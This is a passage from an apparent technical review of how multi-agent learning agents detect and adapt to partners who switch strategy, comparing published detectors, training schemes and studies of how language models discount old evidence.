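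We can apply this rule to the partner from the previous section, whose cooperation rate falls from 0.9 to 0.2. If the agent always predicts cooperation and raises the alarm after three errors in a row, it gives a false alarm about once in 1,100 rounds and detects the switch after 4.8 rounds on average. CUSUM took 4.4 rounds, with a false alarm about once in 1,000, so the simpler rule performs almost as well here. Its weakness is that a single correct prediction resets the count. If the partner switched to repeating two defections and one cooperative move, the rule would never raise the alarm, whereas CUSUM would raise it in the fifth round. The conference summary of DriftER shows a switch at round 750 but gives no delay or false-alarm rate.

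Everett designed the Switching Agent Model (SAM), described in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for both gradual and sudden changes. SAM assumes that the partner follows a particular policy, adds up its errors for that policy rather than counting consecutive ones, and infers a switch when the running total passes a threshold. Everett's abstract gives no switch frequency, delay or false-alarm rate. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* that SAM lacks a precise rule for how old errors fade, and without fading, the total for any partner who acts partly at random would eventually pass the threshold.

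Their own agent, OPS-DeMo, supplies such a rule:

*new running error = old running error + (1 − probability of the move under the assumed policy) − decay*

The running error never goes below zero, as in CUSUM. The decay is a weighted average of the error expected from a partner who follows the assumed policy and the error expected from one who chooses moves at random. The strictness is the weight on the first. At a strictness of 0.9, with a partner expected to cooperate nine times in ten, a defection adds 0.69 and a cooperative move subtracts 0.11, so about six cooperative moves cancel one defection, compared with fewer than two under CUSUM. At a strictness of 1, if the partner has not changed, increases and decreases in the error balance on average, so the error eventually passes any threshold by chance.

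Mridul and colleagues tested strictness values from 0.8 to 0.99 with a partner that chased one of two prey on a grid and switched target every 100 steps. OPS-DeMo identified the partner's current target more accurately as strictness rose. It earned an average of 90.0 points per episode, compared with 60.1 for an agent trained by the same learning method without a partner model. The researchers warn that high strictness can cause false alarms but don't report how often, and they show the delay in detecting a switch only in graphs.

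### Partners who are also tracking the agent

BPR+ and DriftER assume that the partner's next strategy does not depend on what the partner believes about the agent. A more sophisticated partner may run Bayesian policy reuse itself, work out which response the agent has chosen, and switch to a strategy that beats it. An agent that only reacts to such switches always lags behind the partner.

Bayes-ToMoP, from Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, keeps two beliefs. One is the usual belief about the partner's strategy. The other is about what the partner thinks the agent will do. From the latter it predicts the partner's best reply, and combines this prediction with its ordinary belief using a confidence *c* between 0 and 1:

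*combined belief in the predicted strategy = (1 − c) × ordinary belief + c*

The agent multiplies the probability of every strategy except the predicted one by 1 − *c* and gives the remainder to the predicted strategy. If *c* is 0.3 and the agent gave the predicted strategy a 20 per cent chance, that chance rises to 44 per cent. The agent raises *c* while its win rate holds steady or improves and lowers it when the win rate falls. If the win rate drops below a threshold, the agent can set *c* to zero and rely on its ordinary belief, which suits a partner who is not reasoning about the agent.

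Yang and colleagues compared the agents in a simple soccer game on a grid:

| Win rate in soccer | Partner using Bayesian policy reuse | Partner switching among fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian policy reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% |

When two agents that use Bayesian policy reuse play each other, they finish even because neither can predict when the other will switch. Bayes-ToMoP can predict the switch, so it wins almost every game against such an agent. Two Bayes-ToMoP agents also finish even, so the advantage depends on reasoning one level deeper than the partner.

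Bayes-ToMoP is slightly slower against simpler partners, who kept each strategy for 200 episodes, because it first has to establish that they aren't reasoning about it. Yang and colleagues plot these delays without giving numbers, and do not report false alarms. They prove that Bayes-ToMoP eventually identifies any strategy in its library with probability 1, but the proof sets no limit on how long that takes.

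### Training a network to recognise a switch

A designer can also train a neural network to detect switches from examples instead of writing a rule. Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) did this with ConvCPD in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*. At every step, the agent calculates how probable the teammate's move was under each type. It arranges these probabilities as an image, with a row for each type and a column for each recent step. The row for the teammate's current type tends to be the brightest, so the brightness moves to another row after a switch.

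The agent looks for this break with a convolutional network, a kind of neural network widely used to recognise images. With six types there are 30 possible switches from one type to another, so the network has 31 possible outputs, including no switch. When the network detects a switch, the agent discards the evidence from before the change and restarts its Bayesian inference.

In the experiment, two predators had to capture the same one of six stationary prey. A predator that began a capture could not move again, so a wrong guess about its teammate's target could lose the game. The teammate's type was the prey it was pursuing. It followed a planned path but often moved at random, and the settings imply that it took the planned step about 59 per cent of the time when all five moves were open.

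| Steps in the image | Correct answers | Mean squared error in the timing of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 16 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 14 | 53% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 22% | 4.2 |

Longer images improve the network's answers but delay them. The network detects changes in the middle of the image, so with a 20-step image it recognises a switch about ten steps after it happens. Ravula and colleagues don't report how often the teammate switched, and they don't report this delay directly.

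The 20-step version still finished the task fastest over 150 trials, apart from an agent that always knew the teammate's target. With 14 or 10 steps, the team did worse than with an agent that ignored the possibility of switches. A Bayesian change-point detector did worst, which Ravula and colleagues attribute to its assumption that moves between changes come from the same distribution. A teammate's moves depend on where it is standing, so a turn on the way to the same prey can look like a change of target.

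This result is evidence against that detector more than against Bayesian methods in general, because the comparison did not include Bayes' rule with a hazard rate. That method could have used the same type probabilities, which already take the teammate's position into account. There is only indirect evidence on false alarms: when the teammate never switched, the 20-step version took about as long as an agent with no detector, so any false alarms caused little delay.

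In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a trained detector, UA-ToM, on two simulated robot arms sharing a workspace. One arm changed its behaviour once, for example from helping to blocking, between steps 30 and 100 of a 200-step episode. UA-ToM combines errors in predicting that arm's movements with a learned summary of its recent behaviour. Its median delay in detecting the change was 2 steps, or a tenth of a second, compared with 4 steps for a GRU, a standard recurrent network. UA-ToM detected 86 per cent of changes within three steps, compared with 58 per cent for a Bayesian change-point detector and 33 per cent for the GRU.

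These rates count an alarm up to three steps before the switch as a success and leave out alarms at other times, so they do not measure false alarms. Naik and colleagues also write that every method caught every switch within five steps, which is hard to reconcile with their report that a quarter of the GRU's detections took six steps or more. Having a detector cut collisions after the switch from 2.34 to 1.11 per episode. The choice of detector mattered much less, with averages between 0.99 and 1.29, so the extra two steps had little effect on collisions in this task.

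### Monitoring a team's score during training

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) report unusually detailed figures for false alarms in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), monitors only the team's total reward in each episode, so it can run alongside any learning method. It averages the last eight episodes, squares the change in that average from one episode to the next, and smooths the result. A statistical test then compares the ten latest values with earlier ones.

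They tested it on a team of two, in which one agent sees the goal's colour and sends a message that the other uses to find the goal. The task changed once, at episode 20,000 of 40,000. In some runs the landmarks got new colours, and in others the team had to reach a different landmark. These changes were to the task, not to a partner's policy, although they forced both partners to change how they communicate.

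| Detector and change | Average delay in episodes | False alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change |
|---|---|---|
| PPR, new goal | 251 | 10.7 |
| PPR, new colours | 262 | 8.3 |
| Without the squaring stage, new goal | 104 | 298 |
| Without the squaring stage, new colours | 52 | 300 |

The version without squaring has shorter delays, but they are about what chance would produce. It raises a false alarm about every 67 episodes, so even if it could not detect the change, its next alarm would come about 67 episodes later on average. PPR raises a false alarm only about once in 2,000 episodes, so its delays of 251 and 262 episodes probably reflect real detections.

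The evidence is still thin, with three runs for each kind of change. PPR also depends heavily on its settings. With new colours, the delay rose to 674 when PPR averaged over 5 episodes instead of 8, and to 1,100 when it averaged over 10. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva chose 8 using the same three runs they report, so the delay may be longer in new runs.

The published figures for all these agents compare as follows:

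| Agent | Signal | How often the partner or task changes | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR+ | Score in each round | Once in 100 rounds, or every 100 or 200 | 3 rounds for a known type, about 60 for a new one | No figure |
| DriftER | Run of wrong predictions | Once, at round 750, in the summary's example | No figure in the summary | No figure in the summary |
| SAM | Running error | No figure in the abstract | No figure in the abstract | No figure in the abstract |
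| OPS-DeMo | Running error with decay | Every 100 or 200 steps | Graphs only | Mentioned, without a rate |
| Bayes-ToMoP | Scores and win rate | Every 200 episodes | Graphs only | No figure |
| ConvCPD | Probability of recent moves under each type | No figure | No figure, but about 10 steps by design | Indirect evidence only |
| UA-ToM | Prediction errors and learned summary | Once in 200 steps | Median of 2 steps | Outside the detection rate |
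| PPR | Team reward per episode | Once in 40,000 episodes | 251 to 262 episodes | About 1 in 2,000 episodes |

The delays cannot be ranked against each other, because a round of the prisoner's dilemma has one decision and an episode of PPR's task has 25. A short delay is also weak evidence that a detector is good if its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Switches that leave the score unchanged

A partner may change its behaviour without affecting the agent's score, such as when a teammate takes a new route to the same goal in the same time. A detector based on score will miss this change, but one based on the partner's moves can catch it.

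Neither kind of detector helps when the partner's moves also stay the same, as when it switches from always defecting to tit-for-tat while the agent is defecting. In the BPR+ experiments, an agent that had stopped exploring never detected this switch. It averaged 0.99 points a round over the whole game, compared with 2.0 for an agent that knew about the switch at once.

The remedy is to keep trying other moves, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call drift exploration. It raised the average to 1.67 but lowered scores by about 0.05 points a round against most of the other partners. For example, an agent that cooperates once every 20 rounds loses 1 point each time against a partner who always defects, an average of 0.05 a round. If the partner has switched to tit-for-tat, the agent finds out after about ten rounds on average and can then gain 2 points a round, which makes the exploration worthwhile.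 Exploration is riskier when the two are already cooperating, because the test move is then a defection.

Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epistemic Social Learning* that one model can predict a partner better than another before a switch and still lead to worse results afterwards. For example, an agent that always defects can treat tit-for-tat and always defect as one type and still predict every move correctly. Their agent keeps revising its set of types as it plays, with no separate test for a switch. Across twelve small games, it lost less reward after switches than the other methods they tested, including a Bayesian filter that allowed for switches but kept its types fixed.

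### Gradual drift

Tests for a sudden break can be slow to detect gradual change. Suppose a partner who cooperates 90 per cent of the time becomes one percentage point less cooperative each round. An agent that waits for three wrong predictions in a row has an even chance of detecting the change within about 36 rounds, by which time the partner cooperates 54 per cent of the time. An agent that uses a forgetting factor of 0.9 raises no alarm, but its forecast lags the decline by about ten rounds and so is only about 10 percentage points too high.

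PPR is less sensitive to gradual change by design, because it squares the changes in its average. If the team's reward suddenly falls by 8 points, the eight-episode average falls by 1 point per episode for eight episodes, and each square is 1. If the same fall takes 80 episodes, the average falls by 0.1 points per episode, and each square is 0.01.

Methods designed for slow change can do poorly when a partner switches suddenly. In the BPR+ study, WOLF-PHC, a form of Q-learning that adjusts its policy in small steps, averaged 1.60 points a round against the six partners that switched suddenly, while BPR+ averaged 2.23.

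### Strategies outside the library

An agent with a fixed library can only choose the known type that fits best. ConvCPD cannot recognise a seventh type, and Mridul and colleagues leave unknown policies to future work. If none of its stored policies fits the partner, OPS-DeMo could repeatedly report switches, because the running error of whichever policy it assumes would keep returning to the threshold.

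Bayes-ToMoP looks for unknown strategies by checking whether its win rate over a fixed number of recent episodes has fallen below a threshold. Yang and colleagues note that checking more episodes makes the judgement more accurate but slower. In their tests, an agent called Deep BPR+ coped best with a new strategy because it adapted responses it had learned for similar partners instead of learning from scratch.

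DriftER avoids the problem of a missing type by learning a new model after every alarm. But it has to learn again even when the partner returns to an old strategy, which BPR+ can recognise in about three rounds. Both agents also assume that the partner stays the same while they learn. BPR+ needed about 60 rounds to detect and learn the always-defect strategy. A partner who adopted an unfamiliar strategy every 50 rounds would therefore change again before BPR+ had finished, and the new model could mix two strategies.

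## Agents trained to adapt from recent play

Many agents have no change test. They feed the recent history of play into a neural network, which produces the next action directly.

These agents commonly use either a recurrent network or a transformer. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it after every round. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, receives the past rounds as input, up to a maximum called its context window, and learns how much weight to give each one. Either can in principle imitate a plain average, a forgetting factor or Bayes' rule with a hazard rate, and which of these it resembles depends on its training.

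### Why fixed partners in training could slow revision

Training usually pairs the agent with many partners, but changes them only between episodes. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) describes a typical scheme, which draws every agent's policy from a pool at the start of each episode so that no agent relies too heavily on particular teammates.

If the partner never changes during a training episode, every past round is good evidence about it, so an agent that discards old rounds predicts less accurately and scores lower. Training should therefore favour networks that use the whole history, and no episode penalises them for trusting old rounds too much. The best network for this training would update like the Bayesian reasoner with fixed types. In the earlier example, that reasoner needed 28 defections in a row to revise its view after 50 rounds, and it would need more after a longer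 partnership.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, suggest the same possible cause. They write that a fixed network may fail after its rewards change because its training distribution "never invalidates old context". Other possible causes they list are that the agent receives the wrong parts of its history or that the test rewards memorisation. Their survey covers changing environments in general and excludes adaptation to other agents.

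The argument is weaker than it looks because it only describes what the best network would do with histories that occur in training. Suppose the most cooperative partner in the pool defects one time in ten. The chance that it follows a long run of cooperation with twenty straight defections is 1 in 10²⁰, so training gives no feedback on how the network handles such a history. The network might keep predicting cooperation, or it might discard everything it had inferred.

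The pool may also contain partners with fixed rules, such as grim trigger, whose play can look like a switch to a new rule. Training with them exposes an agent to long runs of cooperation that end abruptly, even though no partner changes its rule.

Even a perfect fixed-type reasoner can sometimes revise quickly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with partners that each have five fixed probabilities of cooperating. One applies to the first round, and the others to the four possible outcomes of the round before. All five are random numbers between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor for these partners keeps a separate tally for each outcome and forecasts cooperation with probability

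*(times the partner cooperated after this outcome + 1) ÷ (times this outcome has come up before + 2)*

Suppose both players have cooperated for 50 rounds and the partner then switches to always defect. After the first defection, the agent has cooperated and the partner has defected. This outcome has not occurred before, so the agent has no record of what follows it and forecasts a one-half chance of cooperation. A second defection lowers the forecast to one third, so two defections are enough to bring it below one half, however long the players had cooperated.

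The forecast takes longer to change if the partner has always been a little unreliable. Suppose the partner defected in 5 of the first 50 rounds and cooperated in the round after each defection. The tally of its moves after a defection is then five cooperations out of five, and the forecast falls below one half only after seven defections in a row. After 500 rounds with 50 such lapses, it takes 52 defections in a row.

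A quick reaction to one switch in a partner's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned that partners change. A better test would use a partner who occasionally lapses and vary how long the partnership lasts before the switch.

### Partner swaps in Overcooked

Three studies have swapped an agent's partner partway through. All used versions of Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which cooks prepare and serve dishes against the clock.

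The oldest of these agents is PACE, from *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It shares a kitchen with a partner who has one favourite recipe out of nine and touches only the ingredients and dishes for that recipe. A wall hides part of the kitchen, so PACE has to walk around it to see what the partner is doing. PACE turns each step of past play into a list of numbers, averages the lists within each episode, and then averages the results across episodes. To encourage PACE to go and look, training adds a bonus equal to the probability that a second network, given the same average, assigns to the partner's true identity.

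With partners who stayed the same for five episodes, PACE had a success rate of 0.553. Without the bonus it managed only 0.173. Ma and colleagues then ran ten episodes and replaced the partner after the fifth without telling the agent:

| Agent | Success rate, same partner | Success rate, partner replaced |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.553 | 0.435 |
| Generalist (plain recurrent network) | 0.111 | 0.120 |
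| LIAMX (recurrent network that also learns to predict the partner) | 0.099 | 0.116 |

If PACE did as well as usual in the first five episodes, it succeeded in about 32 per cent of the last five. But PACE did not revise unaided. It had trained only with partners who never change, so Ma and colleagues added a change test like those in the previous section. PACE clears its whole record and starts again if its latest result falls below

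*0.8 × best result so far + 0.2 × worst result so far*

If each episode is scored as a success (1) or a failure (0), any failure after a success triggers the test. Ma and colleagues don't report how often PACE cleared its record needlessly, or how it would have performed without the test.

PACE would probably have revised its model of the partner slowly. Its encoder averages all episodes with equal weight, so after five episodes with the old partner, it would take five with the new one for the new partner's episodes to make up half of the average. Because the average doesn't depend on the order of the episodes, even training with switching partners could not teach this encoder to give recent episodes more weight.

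Fixed partners also affect when an agent looks for information. PACE crossed into the hidden part of the kitchen only about once in five episodes. In a simplified poker game, it played more aggressively in the first ten hands, which revealed the opponent's cards more often. Both habits make sense if the partner never changes, because what the agent learns early stays true. But after a switch, an agent that has stopped looking may not see the new behaviour. Clearing the record prompts PACE to explore again.

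The other two agents scored about as low when the partner never changed as when it did, so they had probably never worked out what the first partner wanted. Their low scores are therefore not evidence that they revise slowly.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison. It describes TALENTS, an agent that sorts the strategies in recorded games into clusters. One network learns to cooperate with all the clusters, meeting one per episode and receiving a label that identifies it. During play there is no label, so a separate rule works out the partner's cluster from its moves:

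1. It multiplies each cluster's weight by a factor that is larger the better the cluster predicted the partner's last move.
2. It rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. It takes a small share α from every weight and divides the total equally among all the clusters.

The last step has the same effect as a hazard rate. With two clusters and a learning rate of 1, setting α to 0.04 makes the rule identical to the Bayesian agent with a 2 per cent hazard rate in the earlier example. Without the last step, the same learning rate gives Bayesian updating that assumes the partner's type never changes.

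To compare the two versions, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the episode, at step 1,200, with one that had different preferences. The version without sharing could not update its belief to match the new partner and earned less in the second half. The paper shows the size of the difference only in a graph.

This is good evidence that assuming fixed partners delays revision, since nothing else differed between the two versions. But the slow version used a hand-written rule, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn the same assumption from fixed partners. The result also suggests a practical remedy, which is to add a separate rule that identifies the partner's current strategy. With such a rule, the cooperating network in TALENTS could handle a switch even though it had trained with only one strategy per episode.

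Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing unaided revision in *CooT*. CooT is a transformer that receives the last five episodes and the current situation, with no separate test for whether its partner has changed. In training, the five episodes always came from one partner, and the network learned to predict what an agent specially trained for that partner would do. Wang and colleagues let CooT play a few episodes with one partner, swapped in another, and counted the episodes until its score reached the level expected with the new partner. The partners included an "active" one that avoids standing still, a "still" one that prefers standing still, and a "dish-averse" one that avoids picking up dishes.

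| Old partner | New partner | Episodes to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Still | 6 |
| Active | Dish-averse | 6 |
| Still | Active | 5 |
| Still | Dish-averse | 2 |
| Dish-averse | Active | 2 |
| Dish-averse | Still | 1 |

The average is 3.67 episodes, which Wang and colleagues describe as rapid. The size of the window may explain much of this figure. CooT drops the oldest episode each time it adds a new one, so by the sixth episode after a swap it has no record of the old partner. The three slowest recoveries are about what one would expect from an agent that weights old and new episodes equally and improves only as the old ones drop out.

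The fastest recovery is not clear evidence of revision either. If the count includes the episode in which the score recovered, CooT's five stored episodes before it contained nothing about the new partner, and its old behaviour may have suited both partners. The best sign that CooT can adapt while its stored episodes still include the old partner is the two recoveries that took two episodes each, but both come from one kitchen layout, with a single figure for each swap.

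Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the argument from fixed partners more directly. They trained a version of CooT on histories cut into blocks of 20 steps and shuffled, and it did as well as the version trained on histories in their original order. When the partner never changes, the order of events over longer stretches seems to carry little useful information, so training does little to make the network give recent play more weight.

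They also found that performance improved as the window grew to five episodes but dropped slightly at seven. They attributed the drop to outdated history, since early episodes show how the partner behaved before CooT had adapted to it. The drop occurred even though they had randomly hidden some older episodes during training to encourage the network to rely on recent ones.

All three agents also did well with human partners, who may well change strategy as they play. But the published scores do not separate learning how a person plays from adjusting after that person changes strategy.

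### When the agent never identifies its first partner

An agent can be slow to give up its model of a partner only if it has formed one. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, found little sign that agents trained with several standard methods form such a model. They trained agents on about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners, then tested them with partners that follow hand-written rules. Each agent played 100 episodes with the same partner, in a version of Overcooked where the agent sees only a five-by-five area.

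They tested three main methods. Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns to continue records of another program improving from poor play to good. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), on which CooT is based, learns to predict an expert's action from examples of play. AMAGO-Offline learns from the same records as AD but is trained directly to get a high score.

| Average score | AD | DPT | AMAGO-Offline | Random moves |
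|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Jing and colleagues also found that scores stayed almost flat as the agents gained experience. The gain in average score from the first 20 episodes to the last 20 was small for every method in both kinds of test. Larger networks, windows of up to 10,000 steps and direct access to the partner's actions did not change the overall result.

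Some of these scores are weak evidence of whether an agent identified its partner, because the most capable partners could do nearly all the cooking themselves. In four of the six familiar kitchens, they earned 35 to 40 points even with a teammate that moved at random. The scores from one kitchen are better evidence. AD averaged −7.9 there and DPT −15.9, while random moves scored 0, so both agents had room to improve during their 100 episodes.

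CooT improved over its first 15 episodes and DPT did not, for reasons that are unclear. CooT's test partners had the same kind of training as the partners it had learned from, which should make them easier to recognise. But when Jing and colleagues tried a similarly mild test, scores rose but still improved little during play. The limited view may be part of the reason, since DPT does not learn to explore, and PACE did badly in its own partly hidden kitchen without the bonus for finding out about its partner.

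A swap test is hard to interpret when an agent identifies its partners poorly. If an agent plays the same average strategy with everyone, its score doesn't drop when its partner changes, because it was never well suited to the first one. An observer who looked only at the score after the swap might conclude that the agent had revised its model immediately. The Generalist and LIAMX show this pattern in the PACE experiment. A test of revision should first establish that the agent does better with its partner than a fixed average strategy would.

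Jing and colleagues kept every partner fixed to isolate the problem of identifying them, and they list changing partners among the cases their benchmark does not cover. An agent that can't identify a fixed partner in 100 episodes is unlikely to identify a new one soon after a switch, when old and new evidence are mixed.

### Identifying a partner within a hundred rounds

Identification works much better in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two moves and no hidden information. In the study by Weis and colleagues, the learning agents were small recurrent networks that played games of 100 rounds. They played half their games with the fixed partners described above and half with another learning agent, and had to work out from the moves alone whom they were facing.

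An agent that trained only with the fixed partners learned to find a good response to each one within a single game. Agents that trained with the full mixture learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then tried two ways of removing the need for agents to identify their partners. In one version, they told each agent at the start of the game who its partner was. In the other, they took away the fixed partners, so each agent only ever met one other learner. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

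Weis and colleagues argue that extortion explains why knowing more about a partner can destroy cooperation, and they tested the steps of this explanation separately. They first showed that an agent that adapts to its partner during the game can be steered. A second agent, trained only against a frozen copy of the first, learned to make cooperation just attractive enough that the first agent cooperated more, while keeping the larger share of the points for itself. When two agents that had learned to do this played each other, each drew the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect. With one of the two training methods, this last step was unstable, and some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

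A partner can therefore exploit an agent that adapts quickly to what the partner has just done. In this study, that risk also led to cooperation, because both sides faced it.

No partner in the study abruptly switched rules during a game, so the results show how agents form a first model of a partner, not how they replace it. The premise of the argument from fixed partners also holds only partly here. The learning partners' weights did not change during a game, so in that sense they followed one rule throughout, but they too were adapting. How often they cooperated after a given outcome could therefore drift during the game, which gave the agents some reason to weigh recent rounds more heavily. The experiments did not test whether the agents learned to do so.

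### Training with partners who switch

None of the agents in these studies trained with partners who switch abruptly within an episode. Ravula and colleagues used examples of switches, but only to train their change detector. Ma and colleagues cite *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) but did not compare PACE with its method.

One could test the argument directly by training two copies of the same network, one with fixed partners and one with partners who switch with a small probability in every round. Each copy would then play with partners who switch after different numbers of rounds. If the argument is right, the first copy's belief lag should grow with the number of rounds before the switch, while the second copy's should hardly depend on it. Both copies would need a context window long enough to hold the whole partnership. Otherwise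 old rounds would drop out of the window, which would hide the difference, as may have happened with CooT.

The second copy should lose little when its partner never changes. In the earlier example, an assumed hazard rate of 2 per cent lowers the forecast for a reliably cooperative partner only from 90 to about 88 per cent. It would lose more from additional false alarms.

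## How language models weigh old evidence against new

Language models learn mostly from text, so the argument about fixed partners in training gives little guidance on how fast they revise their predictions about a partner. When a language model predicts a partner's behaviour from the record of a game, it has to weigh early rounds against recent ones, as it does with any sequence in its prompt. Researchers have measured this weighing mostly with coins, dice and slot machines, because they can then calculate what an ideal reasoner would predict after each observation.

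### Fitting a forgetting factor

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, gave models sequences of 100 observations whose pattern changed at the 51st. In one task, a six-sided die favoured one face, then another. In the other, numbers were scattered around an average that dropped from 2 to −2. Before each observation, the model received all the earlier ones, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to every possible next outcome.

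They compared these forecasts with those of a Bayesian reasoner that discounts its old evidence by a forgetting factor at every step. For each model and task, they looked for the factor that minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's forecasts from the reasoner's, summed over all 100 steps. Lorden's formula for the shortest delay uses the same measure.

A factor of 1 would mean that old evidence keeps its full weight. Every fitted factor was below 1, for both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. (A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one is trained further to follow requests.) The instruction-tuned versions discounted old evidence faster.

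Zhang and colleagues show their factors only in a chart, but an earlier study with nearly the same design, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), gives its own as numbers. It used a coin that landed on heads 75 per cent of the time for 50 flips and 25 per cent for the next 50. A factor γ corresponds to an effective memory of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) flips, the total weight of all past flips if the newest counts as 1. The last column applies each factor to a partner whose forecast chance of cooperating starts at 90 per cent.

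| Model | Fitted factor | Effective memory in flips | Defections in a row that bring the forecast below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 7 |

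If these models treated a partner's moves like coin flips, they would need between one and seven defections to revise their forecasts, compared with 28 for the Bayesian agent with fixed types in the earlier example. Most would revise too quickly. With a factor below one half, the newest observation outweighs all the earlier ones together, so a single slip by a reliable partner would reverse the forecast. Even if the coin's chance of heads stayed at 75 per cent, forecasts made with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's factor would typically miss that figure by about 31 percentage points, compared with 11 for Llama-3.1-8B's.

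Instruction tuning shortened the memory of Llama and Gemma but lengthened Mistral's from about three flips to eleven, so the link Zhang and colleagues found does not always hold. Both studies used only small models released by 2024. Gupta and colleagues found no clear effect of size on learning from examples among models of up to 12 billion parameters.

### What the fitted factors leave open

A factor below 1 shows that a model adapts faster than a plain average would, but not that old evidence fades at a constant rate. An agent with a hazard rate, which discards old evidence mainly after a surprise, would also get a factor below 1 if there were a change halfway through the sequence. Neither study fitted such an agent for comparison.

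Zhang and colleagues also argue that the models update soundly, because their forecasts stayed close to those of the best-fitting forgetful reasoner. The difference between the two typically made up less than 13 per cent of the models' total error. The rest was the difference between that reasoner's forecasts and the true probabilities, which is partly caused by forgetting if the reasoner has a short memory. The models therefore forget in a regular way, but may still predict poorly because of it.

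The cause of the forgetting is unclear. It may be attention, the weight that a transformer gives to each part of its input. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the quality of updating is unrelated to the amount of attention, but in their results they report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past evidence and departures from the fitted reasoner, and conclude that attention is the main influence. That correlation comes from one model on the die task, and it may arise only because both quantities change as the history gets longer. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between attention and the quality of the estimate (0.02 and −0.03).

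Zhang and colleagues also sorted one model's internal states into two groups, which almost perfectly matched the observations before and after the change. This could mean the model registered the change quickly. But the change came exactly halfway, so the internal states could also have split near the middle if they drifted steadily as the prompt got longer.

Gupta and colleagues also compared telling a model about a coin with showing it example flips. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on base models, which gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. As few as three example flips improved the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not make them fully accurate. Telling a model that a partner's behaviour has changed may therefore have less effect than showing it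 a few rounds of the new behaviour, at least for models like these.

### Too much confidence from the same flips

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 flips of coins that landed on heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Each coin's probability of heads stayed fixed, so every flip deserved equal weight. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50 per cent. Larger models told the coins apart better but often pushed their forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent.

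This overshooting is different from forgetting. A model with a short memory makes forecasts that jump around after each flip but average close to the true rate. When a model overshoots, its forecast for the next flip may be too confident even if it takes every earlier flip into account.

The prompts also included running totals of heads and tails, which could matter a lot after a change. Suppose a model confidently predicts whichever outcome is ahead in the totals. After 45 cooperative moves in 50 rounds, it would take 41 defections in a row for defections to take the lead, so the model would be very slow to revise its confident prediction. The same model might revise after two defections if it saw only the list of moves. Samanta and colleagues did not test this, because their coins never changed.

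The layout of the evidence affected the models' forecasts. Qwen 2.5 3B's forecasts were off by an average of 26 percentage points when each flip arrived in a separate message, and by 15 when flips arrived ten at a time. The gap between separate messages and a single prompt was smaller for larger models.

Another of their tasks was closer to modelling a partner. The model saw 50 film ratings by one user and had to work out which of four types of viewer the user was. After each rating, the conversation included the model's latest guess, which could have anchored later ones. Larger models still became more confident in the right type as ratings accumulated, so seeing their earlier guesses didn't stop them from revising. But the main results all come from this condition, so they don't show how much the guesses slowed revision. Models that identified the user's type better also didn't always predict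 ratings better. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match with the Bayesian answer and 100 the greatest possible difference, Llama 70B scored 45 for the user's type and Llama 3B scored 61. For the user's rating of a new film, Llama 70B scored 53 and Llama 3B scored 28.

### Reversal learning

In reversal learning, a test from psychology, the better of two options becomes the worse one without warning. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave this test to 16 models released by early 2025. One option paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after trial 20. The five lowest-scoring models kept favouring the option that had been better. Most of the others followed a rule called win-stay, lose-switch, repeating a choice if it paid out and switching if it didn't.

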